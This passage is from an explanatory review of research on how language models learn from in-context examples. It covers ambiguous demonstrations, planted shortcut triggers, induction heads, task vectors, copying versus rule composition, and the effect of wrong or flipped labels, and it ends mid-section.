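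Instruction tuning seems to have made the sentiment reading harder to override in some cases. With disambiguating examples, the base model reached 26.9% on punctuation and 64.8% on length, while the instruction-tuned model reached 2.0% and 23.9%.

### AmbiBench

Reviews come with a strong association to sentiment. Tamkin and colleagues avoided such associations by building their benchmark, AmbiBench, from template sentences like the one about the duck in the canyon. It has six tasks in three pairs:

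- whether the subject is a person or an animal, paired with whether the place is indoors or outdoors;
- whether a leader is religious or secular, paired with "he" or "she";
- whether a noun is a proper name, paired with whether the sentence contains a negation.

The answer is always the letter X or Y, and the letters are randomly assigned to the values. Each model received 720 different prompts at each level of instruction, and another 720 in the test that varied the number of labelled sentences from zero to 20.

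In that longer test, the two features vary independently from sentence to sentence. The first labelled sentence always fits both. Each later one has an even chance of ruling out the wrong feature, so the probability that the examples are still ambiguous after n sentences is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/8 after four and 1/128 after eight. The study's ideal Bayesian learner therefore seldom has to guess after the first few sentences, and missing information can't explain a model's errors late in the sequence.

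This test compared the models with 96 people, 16 for each feature. Each person saw one sequence and guessed each label before seeing the correct one. Their accuracy was about the same as that of two base models, AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo and OpenAI's much smaller curie, and clearly below that of text-davinci-002. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling text-davinci-002's performance superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted by the time they reached the twentieth sentence. The human scores with instructions come from only 84 people, who each answered one prompt, so each score for a single task is based on between five and nine answers.

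Larger models weren't always more accurate. Among OpenAI's base models, curie beat the larger davinci throughout, and training with human feedback lowered accuracy at curie's size but raised it greatly at davinci's. Even the two best models couldn't reliably name the withheld category when Tamkin and colleagues asked for it after 20 examples. They sometimes succeeded, mostly when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but struggled with the other four categories. Checking a prompt by asking the model to describe the rule may therefore mislead an author, at least with models of that generation.

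The best evidence on why some models handled ambiguity better comes from fine-tuning. Tamkin and colleagues trained the base model davinci further on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the remaining pair, repeating this three times with a different pair left out. In every case the fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002, and it was ahead over the first eight examples. A control version, trained on the same kinds of sentence but with only one feature varying in each prompt, did not improve. So the gain came from practice at telling two candidate features apart, which fits the idea that the mixed prompts in InstructGPT's training data gave it similar practice. It is less clear how well the skill transfers to other kinds of task, because the new tasks had the same templates and two-feature structure as the old ones.

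A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to ordinary use. An employee asks a model for commands that create storage folders on Amazon's cloud service. By chance, both examples in the prompt are for people with Japanese names and put the folder in Amazon's data centres in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The region could be a fixed company setting, or it could depend on the person's name. text-davinci-002 sometimes chose a different region, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example that paired a name of the same origin as the query's with the Japanese region made its answers for that group nearly perfect. The employee might not notice a changed region in a long command with many settings.

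### Shortcuts in the demonstrations

A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the examples but stops doing so later. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts. In a prompt with four labelled reviews, they added a trigger, either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one label, so that the label fitted both the sentiment and the trigger. They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the opposite sentiment and measured the fall in accuracy.

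With the trigger word, the accuracy of GPT2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 63.5% to 22.0% on one set of film reviews. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model was mostly following the trigger. On another set, the accuracy of OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the trigger word and to 62.3% with the trigger sentence. Controls made it unlikely that the added text had simply confused the models. Accuracy shifted by a few points at most in nearly every case when only the demonstrations contained triggers, and by less than four points when only the test reviews did.

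These results seem to conflict with those of Si and colleagues, whose GPT-3 models followed sentiment over the presence of a word such as "food" more than 95% of the time. The models explain part of the difference, since GPT2-large could barely do the task to begin with and OPT-13B still got most of the altered reviews right. The trigger's position probably explains another part. Tang and colleagues put the trigger in a fixed spot just before the label, and found that it hurt performance most there and least at random positions.

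They also found that in a prompt with eight demonstrations, a trigger in only one of them lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four. A writing style could also serve as the trigger. Rewriting the examples for one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible noticeably lowered accuracy. Choosing the demonstrations that had scored best on ordinary test cases did not protect against triggers. Using more demonstrations generally reduced the effect but did not remove it.

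Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely on shortcuts more, but their data only partly support this. The smallest GPT-2 model lost at most about two points with the trigger word, but it scored only about 50% without a trigger, and it lost 42.5 points on product reviews with the trigger sentence. Among the OPT models, the largest lost the most in three of the four comparisons on film reviews. On product reviews with the trigger sentence, however, it lost 35 points while the smaller ones lost between 49 and 59. When the task was to extract a film director's name from a sentence, the 1.3-billion-weight model lost 15.6 points with the trigger word and the 13-billion-weight model lost 6.6.

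In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) cite several studies that found larger models more prone to shortcuts. One explanation they discuss is that larger models make better use of examples in general, including their accidental patterns. They also distinguish instinctive shortcuts, which are preferences a model has before it sees any examples, from acquired shortcuts, which it learns from the examples. They think instinctive shortcuts can make acquired ones easier to learn. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) reports that statistical cues such as length had received little attention in this research.

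### What is known about newer models

All the models above are obsolete, and there appears to be no published rerun of Si and colleagues' test or of AmbiBench on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still rely on the old findings. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, cites 2023 work on GPT models as evidence that models tend to follow sentiment over lexical markers. At least one current model would probably do better than 2% at sorting reviews by punctuation after eight clear counterexamples, but that is a guess.

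The closest recent evidence comes from visual puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around ideas such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave its 480 tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the rule and the answer. They sorted the rules by hand into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples but weren't intended, and those that didn't fit.

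Given grids written out as numbers, o3 at medium effort reached 77.1% accuracy, against 73.0% for people, but the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one task the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

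The comparison with people isn't quite even. The participants saw pictures, in which colours have no order, while the models received numbers, so only the models could use numerical order, an incidental feature. When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures, accuracy fell sharply (o3 scored 5.6% at medium effort without tools), but a substantial share of the models' rules still captured the intended idea. The human rules also came only from tasks that people had solved correctly, which probably makes people's results look better.

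*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of such puzzles to test whether models still apply a rule when incidental details change. The researchers generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and checked by hand that the demonstrations were enough to determine the rule. They used ten grids so that a model couldn't succeed by relying on particular colours or arrangements. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tried, got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks.

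That second figure is not as bad as it sounds. A model with an independent 63.5% chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so successes clearly cluster by task, as they would if a model often either found the rule or missed it. Some failures must also be slips in applying a rule the model had found. The study did not test the leading companies' closed models.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the newest models follow a rule shown in the examples when it shouldn't apply to the query. It uses 700 false theories, collected or invented, in subjects such as physics and history, with demonstrations that apply each one consistently. Wording in the prompt hints that the theory is, for example, somebody's personal idea, and the final question calls for the real answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the six leading models compared, giving the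 real answer in 49.6% of cases and the false theory's answer in 40.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the real answer in 12.9% of cases and the false theory's in 81.9%.

The demonstrations had more influence than the words around them. In tests on Qwen3 base models, removing the demonstrations raised the share of real answers by about 30 points on average, counting only answers that matched either reality or the theory. Removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5 points. From the smallest to the largest of these models, accuracy on ordinary in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the share of real answers fell slightly, from 27.6% to 24.1%.

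In 2023 an instruction-tuned model kept to its own reading of the task despite eight counterexamples, and in 2026 models followed a handful of examples over textbook facts. The tests differ too much for this to count as a trend. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, only one rule fits the demonstrations, so the model has to decide whether that rule applies to the question rather than which feature to follow. The hints it has to rely on are ones a reasonable reader might also miss. A shop owner would run a similar risk if she pasted in replies written before her refund policy changed and mentioned the change only in passing.

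## Copying and rule-building inside the model

A model's answers show which feature it followed, but not how it arrived at them. When a model's weights are public, researchers can change one part of the network while it runs and measure how the answer changes. Such experiments have found parts that repeat text from the prompt and parts that carry a summary of the task.

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, and updates that state in a series of layers. In attention, the state at one position takes in information from the states at earlier positions, giving some more weight than others. Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and can pick up different information.

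### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that repeats earlier text. Suppose a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has copied information about each token into the state of the next, so the state at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, then attends from the new "Mrs" to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. In general, the induction head completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify such heads by testing them on repeated strings of random tokens.

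Copying can also lead a model to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads appeared early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and models became much better at using earlier text in the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing prediction errors at the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. The gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. In terms of probability, the models went from giving the correct token at most 16% more probability at the 500th position than at the 50th to giving it about 50% more.

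Olsson and colleagues also intervened on models to test whether induction heads cause the ability to use earlier text, rather than merely appearing alongside it. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, since the circuit needs two layers. After a small change to the architecture that let a single layer form them, one-layer models did learn to use earlier text. Removing induction heads from trained models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all of this ability. The researchers did not have such removals for full-scale models and call their evidence there mainly correlational. They also measured how well models use earlier text to predict text in general, not how well they follow a handful of demonstrations.

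They suggest that large models have a looser version of the circuit, which matches similar things rather than identical ones. For the shop, a complaint about a chipped plate would then lead the model to draw on the reply about the cracked mug. This would explain a lot of few-shot behaviour without reference to what the owner wants, but the evidence is indirect.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automatic search to extract 75 copying circuits from five models in EleutherAI's Pythia family. The circuits did the same job, but their connections differed depending on how common the copied tokens were, which is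 a reason not to speak of a single copying circuit. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Literal copying can't explain how a model completes "Corn →" with "Yellow" after seeing "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", because "Yellow" appears nowhere in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the examples into a single internal state and then applies that state to the query:

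T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here S is the set of examples, x is the query and T is the whole model. A stands for the early layers, which turn the examples into a "task vector", and f for the later layers, which apply the vector to the query. They tested this in three steps:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the state at the last arrow in a middle layer. The dummy ensures that the saved state contains nothing about corn.
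2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, with no examples, and overwrite the state at the arrow in the same layer with the saved one.
3. Read off the answer.

On 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, the seven models kept about 80 to 90% of their accuracy when given the vector instead of the examples. With neither, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

The vector could override the examples in the prompt. When those examples put verbs into the past tense but the inserted vector came from a prompt for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts of this type, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. Vectors from different examples of the same task were also close to one another, so they seem to keep the task and lose much of the examples' wording.

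Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this summary. They first recorded each head's average output on good prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer showed the task, and restored one head at a time to its recorded average:

effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head restored) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

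A head has a large effect if its output alone moves the model towards the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues took the ten heads out of 448 with the largest average effect and summed their outputs to get a function vector. These heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples. Some, but not all, behaved like induction heads on other text.

On queries that GPT-J could answer when given ten examples, adding a vector taken from examples raised its accuracy without any examples in the prompt from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The method also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector added to the prompt 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym in 55.2% of cases, compared with 1.5% without it. It produced the antonym almost as often (52.7%) when the prompt was a request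 for a synonym. In these models, then, a state taken from examples can outweigh the wording of the prompt.

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the vector forms, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the process as poorly understood, though it conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. The tasks studied are also far simpler than answering customers. In Hendel and colleagues' tests, each answer was a single token.

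The most important limitation for reading intent is that the researchers picked tasks with one intended rule. They did not extract a vector from underspecified demonstrations, such as Si and colleagues' film and restaurant reviews. Inserting such a vector before a positive restaurant review would help show whether the vector holds sentiment, subject or a mixture, and whether the model has dropped one reading before it reaches the query.

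### A test with made-up words

Copying a similar example and applying a rule usually give the same answer, as they would in the owner's ten trial refunds. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which the answers differ. Each prompt defines a tiny invented language. In one, the ending "-il" means small, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many, and a line with its own made-up word illustrates each ending. Further lines show three of the four possible combinations:

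| | One | Many |
|---|---|---|
| Small | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| Big | zud-or-um | ? |

The model must then give the "big" and "many" form of a new word, "wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings from the nearest example, the one for "big one", gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't rely on a form memorized in training.

Let p_r be the probability the model gives to the rule-consistent answer, wug-or-nak, and p_c the probability it gives to the copied one, wug-or-um. The measure is

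P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

If the model gives the copied answer a probability of 3% and the rule-consistent answer 1%, P(copy) is 0.75, even though the model will most likely write something else. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the right answer ranked first among all four combinations of endings, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They then looked at what the model wrote without candidates to choose from.

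Of the 17 models tested, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. The table shows nine of the 17, with each model's number of weights in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Model | P(copy) | Right form ranked first | Wrote the right form | Wrote the copied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
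| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% | 0% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Even the models that preferred the copied answer did not always write it. Pythia 410M most often stopped after one ending.

Yang and colleagues say that size does not explain the grouping, since Pythia 12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B follows the rule. This is true across families, but within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, copying falls steadily as models get larger, so size does seem to help when the training recipe stays similar. The Pythia models show no clear trend.

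Blocking attention from the answer position to selected words showed which part of the prompt controlled the answer. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the misleading "-um" in the nearest example changed the average preference from about 8 to 1 for the copied answer to about 13 to 1 for the right one. Qwen3 8B very strongly preferred the right answer, but blocking the word "many" in the question changed its preference to about 4 to 1 for the copied answer. The models that copied depended more on the nearest example, while those that followed the rule depended more on the question.

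A model that answers "wug-or-nak" is following definitions given in the prompt, so it doesn't need to guess what the author meant. The shop owner's replies don't come with a line explaining that an apology means the shop was at fault, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model would work that out.

### How the balance changes during training

Yang and colleagues ran the same test on copies of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, that were saved at many points in its training. The next table shows roughly how much text the model had been trained on when each change occurred.

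| Change | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the new word, such as "wug" | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right first ending on its own | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt has already shown, at least half the time | 224 billion |
| Usually gives the right second ending on its own | 338 billion |
| The question starts to affect the answer more than the nearest example does | between 336 and 630 billion |
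| Ranks the missing form first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form, without candidates, in 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

For roughly a trillion tokens, the model's answers depended mainly on the question but were no more accurate than guesses. A test that recorded only accuracy would have missed the change. On a fresh set of prompts, accuracy passed chance somewhat later, at about 1.8 trillion tokens.

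The order is less certain in other models. Yang and colleagues followed 17 training runs, and seven ended above chance. Three of those, including OLMo-2-7B, met every criterion for control changing before accuracy. One older OLMo run broke the pattern. In the ten that ended below chance, the question never gained lasting control. When they replaced word endings with short codes, control and accuracy changed at about the same time in OLMo-2-7B, so the long delay may be specific to the word-ending version of the task.

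The Pythia models may copy partly because they were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B needed for its change of control. But short training can't be the whole reason, since OLMoE, another Ai2 model, still preferred the copied answer after 5 trillion tokens.

More training does not always favour general rules, either. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares a model's predictions with those of two idealised predictors. One generalises, by inferring the task from the context, and the other memorises the tasks in the training data. If d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, h is the model, G the generalising predictor and M the memorising one, then

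r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M)

relative distance = (r + 1) / 2

The result is 0 when the model matches the generalising predictor, 1 when it matches the memorising one, and 0.5 when it is equally far from both. For a given variety of training tasks, models that train for long enough cross 0.5 from generalising to memorising, which researchers call transience. A plausible reason is that models learn a general strategy first because it is simpler, but stored knowledge of the training tasks predicts those tasks better once the model has had time to acquire it. A model trained on a large part of the web sees a far greater variety of tasks, which may be why OLMo-2-7B moved in the other direction.

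### Why removing the copying isn't enough

Yang and colleagues tested whether copying merely hides an answer that the model can already produce, in which case weakening the heads responsible should bring that answer out. They took SmolLM2-360M, a small model with a strong preference for copying, and trained it further, penalising the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer whenever those heads attended to the misleading ending. The heads' attention to the ending dropped from about a third to less than 1%, but P(copy) was still 0.56 and 0.57 in the two runs, and the model never wrote the right form.

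The formula for P(copy) helps explain why. It compares only two candidates, so P(copy) can fall because the copied answer has become less likely, even if the right answer is no likelier than before. The model still needs a way to build "wug-or-nak" from its parts. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the internal state at the word for the requested meaning ("many", say) with the state from a prompt that asked for the other meaning ("one"). Pythia models then wrote the newly requested form 59 to 69% of the time if the prompt had already shown that combination of endings, but at most 8% of the time if it hadn't, because they had registered the request but could not assemble the answer.

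Yang and colleagues supplied the missing ability by continuing to train the larger SmolLM2-1.7B with 3% of its text replaced by invented documents that define endings and then use them. After a billion tokens, the model wrote the right form 99% of the time, compared with 1% when trained on ordinary text. Natural passages that define a term and use it later made no difference. The skill stayed narrow, however, and similar training did not reliably improve five other models on different tasks that involve combining parts.

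Pruning has worked better on easier tasks. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, define a copying error as a wrong answer that is also the answer to one of the examples. To find the neurons behind such errors, they gave models prompts that paired words with their number of vowels, and kept the prompts that led to copying. They scored each neuron by raising its value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the gap between the probabilities of the copied and correct answers. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, using further vowel-counting prompts to choose the layer and the share of neurons to remove (1 to 10%).

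Most errors that three small models made on three simple tasks, such as forming plurals, were copying errors. Ali and colleagues report that removing the neurons improved results across a wide range of tasks without a new search for each task, and produced better task vectors. This need not conflict with Yang and colleagues' result. A model that knows plurals may only need to stop copying to answer correctly, whereas SmolLM2-360M apparently had no right answer to fall back on.

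The definition of a copying error also assumes that the correct rule is known. Ali and colleagues illustrate vowel counting with "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", where the right answer is 3 and an answer of 1 would count as copying. But the two examples also fit a rule that counts words or capital letters, and 1 is correct under either. Their test words came from a dictionary, so this ambiguity is probably rare in the data. Still, the example shows that it is hard to tell a copied answer from a reasonable reading of the examples using the output alone. The same problem arises in classification, where most wrong labels will have appeared in the prompt and so count as copies.

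### Examples that bring stored information into use

Pythia's failure to assemble an answer from information it had already taken in has a parallel in a task about maps. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed fruits on a grid and gave models a list of the fruits met on a random walk from square to square. Each prompt then included a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit was two squares to the right of the first. The models had to apply the same move to another fruit, which required working out the map from the walk.

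Models did poorly with one map alone but improved when the prompt first included worked cases with other maps, each with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits were in different places on each map, so the model couldn't reuse an earlier one. In the main experiment, three Qwen3 base models improved on all five grid layouts, and the gains levelled off as the number of cases approached 32.

Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple readout, called a probe, to tell from the models' internal states which fruits were neighbours. The probe did equally well with and without worked cases in the prompt, so the cases had not given the models a better map of the fruits. They had changed how the states encoded the map, since a probe trained on prompts with worked cases failed on prompts without them. The researchers then erased the map from the states and, for comparison, erased an unrelated part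 of the same size. Erasing the map did more harm when the prompt contained worked cases, which suggests that the cases led the model to use information it already had.

Only part of the improvement comes from this. Matsutani and colleagues note that models may also learn shortcuts from the worked examples, such as ruling out some candidate answers. They also found gains on the ARC puzzles when the worked examples were based on other rules, but they scored those puzzles by the share of squares with the right colour. By that measure, returning the input grid unchanged would score 51% on the first version of ARC and 57% on the second.

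## Whether the labels have to be right

Examples can prompt a model to use information it has already stored, as they did with the fruit maps. If that is most of what examples do, their answers may not need to be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, and in one version the researchers replaced every label with one picked at random from the task's possible labels.

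Across six models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with no demonstrations generally did clearly worse than prompts with randomly labeled ones, so the examples helped even when their labels contained no information about the inputs.

In a task with two labels, about eight of the 16 random labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on prompts containing examples, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

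To find out where the benefit came from, they changed other parts of the examples:

- Random sentences from unrelated text in place of the inputs lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- Random English words in place of the labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.
- Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, were about as good as no examples or worse.

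Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly convey the set of possible labels, the kind of input and the format. The model has already learned in training to associate a glowing review with the word "positive". If so, labelling the examples carelessly would produce much the same classifier as labelling them carefully.

### Why the small loss was partly an average

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 classification datasets and found that the average hid large differences. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was as much as 80 points higher than with entirely wrong ones. To compare datasets, the study fitted a straight line

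y = β₀ + β₁s

where y is accuracy, s is the percentage of correct labels in the prompt, and β₁ is the sensitivity to label errors. In one set-up the average sensitivity was 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong would cost about 31 points. Across datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The lowest values mostly came from tasks that the models could hardly do even with correct labels, where wrong labels had little accuracy to destroy.

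The effect of wrong labels also depended on how the answer was chosen. The usual method picks the label that is most probable given the input. Min and colleagues also used a "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable and is less sensitive to wrong labels. They used the channel method in their best-known comparison.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, added three more reasons why Min and colleagues found only a small loss from random labels. Min and colleagues always used 16 examples, but random labels do more harm as a prompt gets longer. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. They also measured only final answers, and a model can become much less certain of an answer without changing it. When Kossen and colleagues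 measured probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse with random labels on all nine of their tasks.

Min and colleagues themselves reported a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on one financial dataset. The evidence supports a narrower claim than their original one. Random labels often reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar tasks, with a modest number of examples and models of up to about 20 billion weights.

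### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explained much of the disagreement by separating two abilities. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the look of the inputs and the labels, then does it as it would have anyway. In task learning, it picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the pairs themselves. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

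p(answer | query, paired examples) = p(answer | query, inputs, labels)

A model that has the inputs and the labels, but not which label goes with which input, would give the same answer if the labels were shuffled among the examples. Changing the labels in other ways shows which ability a model is using.

| Labels in the examples | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning the pairs |
|---|---|---|
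| Correct | The true label | The true label |
| Random | The true label | No consistent rule to learn |
| Flipped ("positive" and "negative" exchanged) | The true label | The opposite label |
| Abstract (such as 0 and 1, assigned at random) | No basis for choosing | The symbol for the true label |

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of many sizes. They reassigned the abstract symbols for each prompt because a model trained on ordinary text associates even "0" with "negative".

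With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Given eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 points. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Models learned sentiment tasks more easily than entailment tasks, where they seemed to rely more on what they already knew.

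Pan and colleagues point out that a model may still rely partly on recognition when it succeeds with abstract labels. It could recognise that a list of film reviews calls for sentiment, and then only have to learn that 1 stands for "positive". Kossen and colleagues set a harder test using private messages that two of them had exchanged, which could not have been in any training data. The model had to say which of the two wrote each message. All but one of the models beat guessing, and larger models did better. So models can learn a new link between text and label from examples, although they may already know in general how one person's writing differs from another's.

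### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels put the two abilities in conflict. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They did not flip the test labels, so a model that followed fully flipped examples would score well below 50%.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels in the prompt's examples to 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. The largest models in Google's PaLM family and OpenAI's Codex family also fell far below chance. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance.

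Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" similarly reduced accuracy a lot in small models and only a little in large ones. On an entailment dataset, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, and only the 540-billion-weight model learned the task.

Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned the labels "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, with a gain of 9.6 points at the smallest model size. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance even when every label was flipped, while PaLM's accuracy fell to 31%. Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning used ordinary label words, which probably strengthened their usual meanings. text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned but followed the flipped labels, so the result seems to depend on the kind of tuning.

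The same text-davinci-002 kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when Si and colleagues gave it counterexamples showing that the labels followed punctuation. Getting a model to swap the names of two familiar categories seems to be easier than getting it to sort by a category it wouldn't have considered, though Wei and colleagues, who swapped the names, also gave the model twice as many examples as Si and colleagues did.

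Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. When they filled the prompt with examples, even smaller models followed the flipped labels more often than chance. The models were still less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap levelled off without closing. Telling the models about the flip helped when there were few examples but made no difference when there were many. When the labels were the letters A and B, models learned them equally easily whichever letter stood for which class. These labels were harder to learn than the usual ones but easier than flipped ones.

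### Where false examples take effect

A model that answers "negative" to a glowing review after seeing examples with flipped labels may still compute the correct answer at an earlier layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for that answer with the logit lens, which applies the network's last step to the internal state at an earlier layer. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

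Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the labels in the prompt were correct or false. At about the same depth in nearly every dataset, the two began to differ, and accuracy with false labels fell through the remaining layers. In GPT-J, switching off everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.5 points. The gain with false labels was smaller in the other two models reported in detail, at less than one point for GPT-NeoX.

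Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the later layers. When "beet" follows examples that label vegetables as "sport", these heads attend to the word "sport" next to "tomato" and "garlic" and make it more likely as the answer. They resemble induction heads, but match items by category instead of by exact word. The researchers picked out five of these heads using one small artificial dataset. Removing them reduced the gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average across 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads did almost nothing.

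Halawi and colleagues call the late decline "overthinking", a name that fits only if the prompt's author wanted the true labels. An author who swapped the labels on purpose would want those five heads left in place, since they help the model follow her examples. The early layers also depend on what the label words mean. In a second test, on a set of film reviews, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", and the early layers no longer did better than chance with false examples.

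### Newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that flipped labels still cause trouble, at least for small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight such models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, up to eight examples of each of eight tasks. The paper's headline figure is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts answers matching both the true label and its flipped version, which no answer can do. The accuracy figures are more useful. These are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples:

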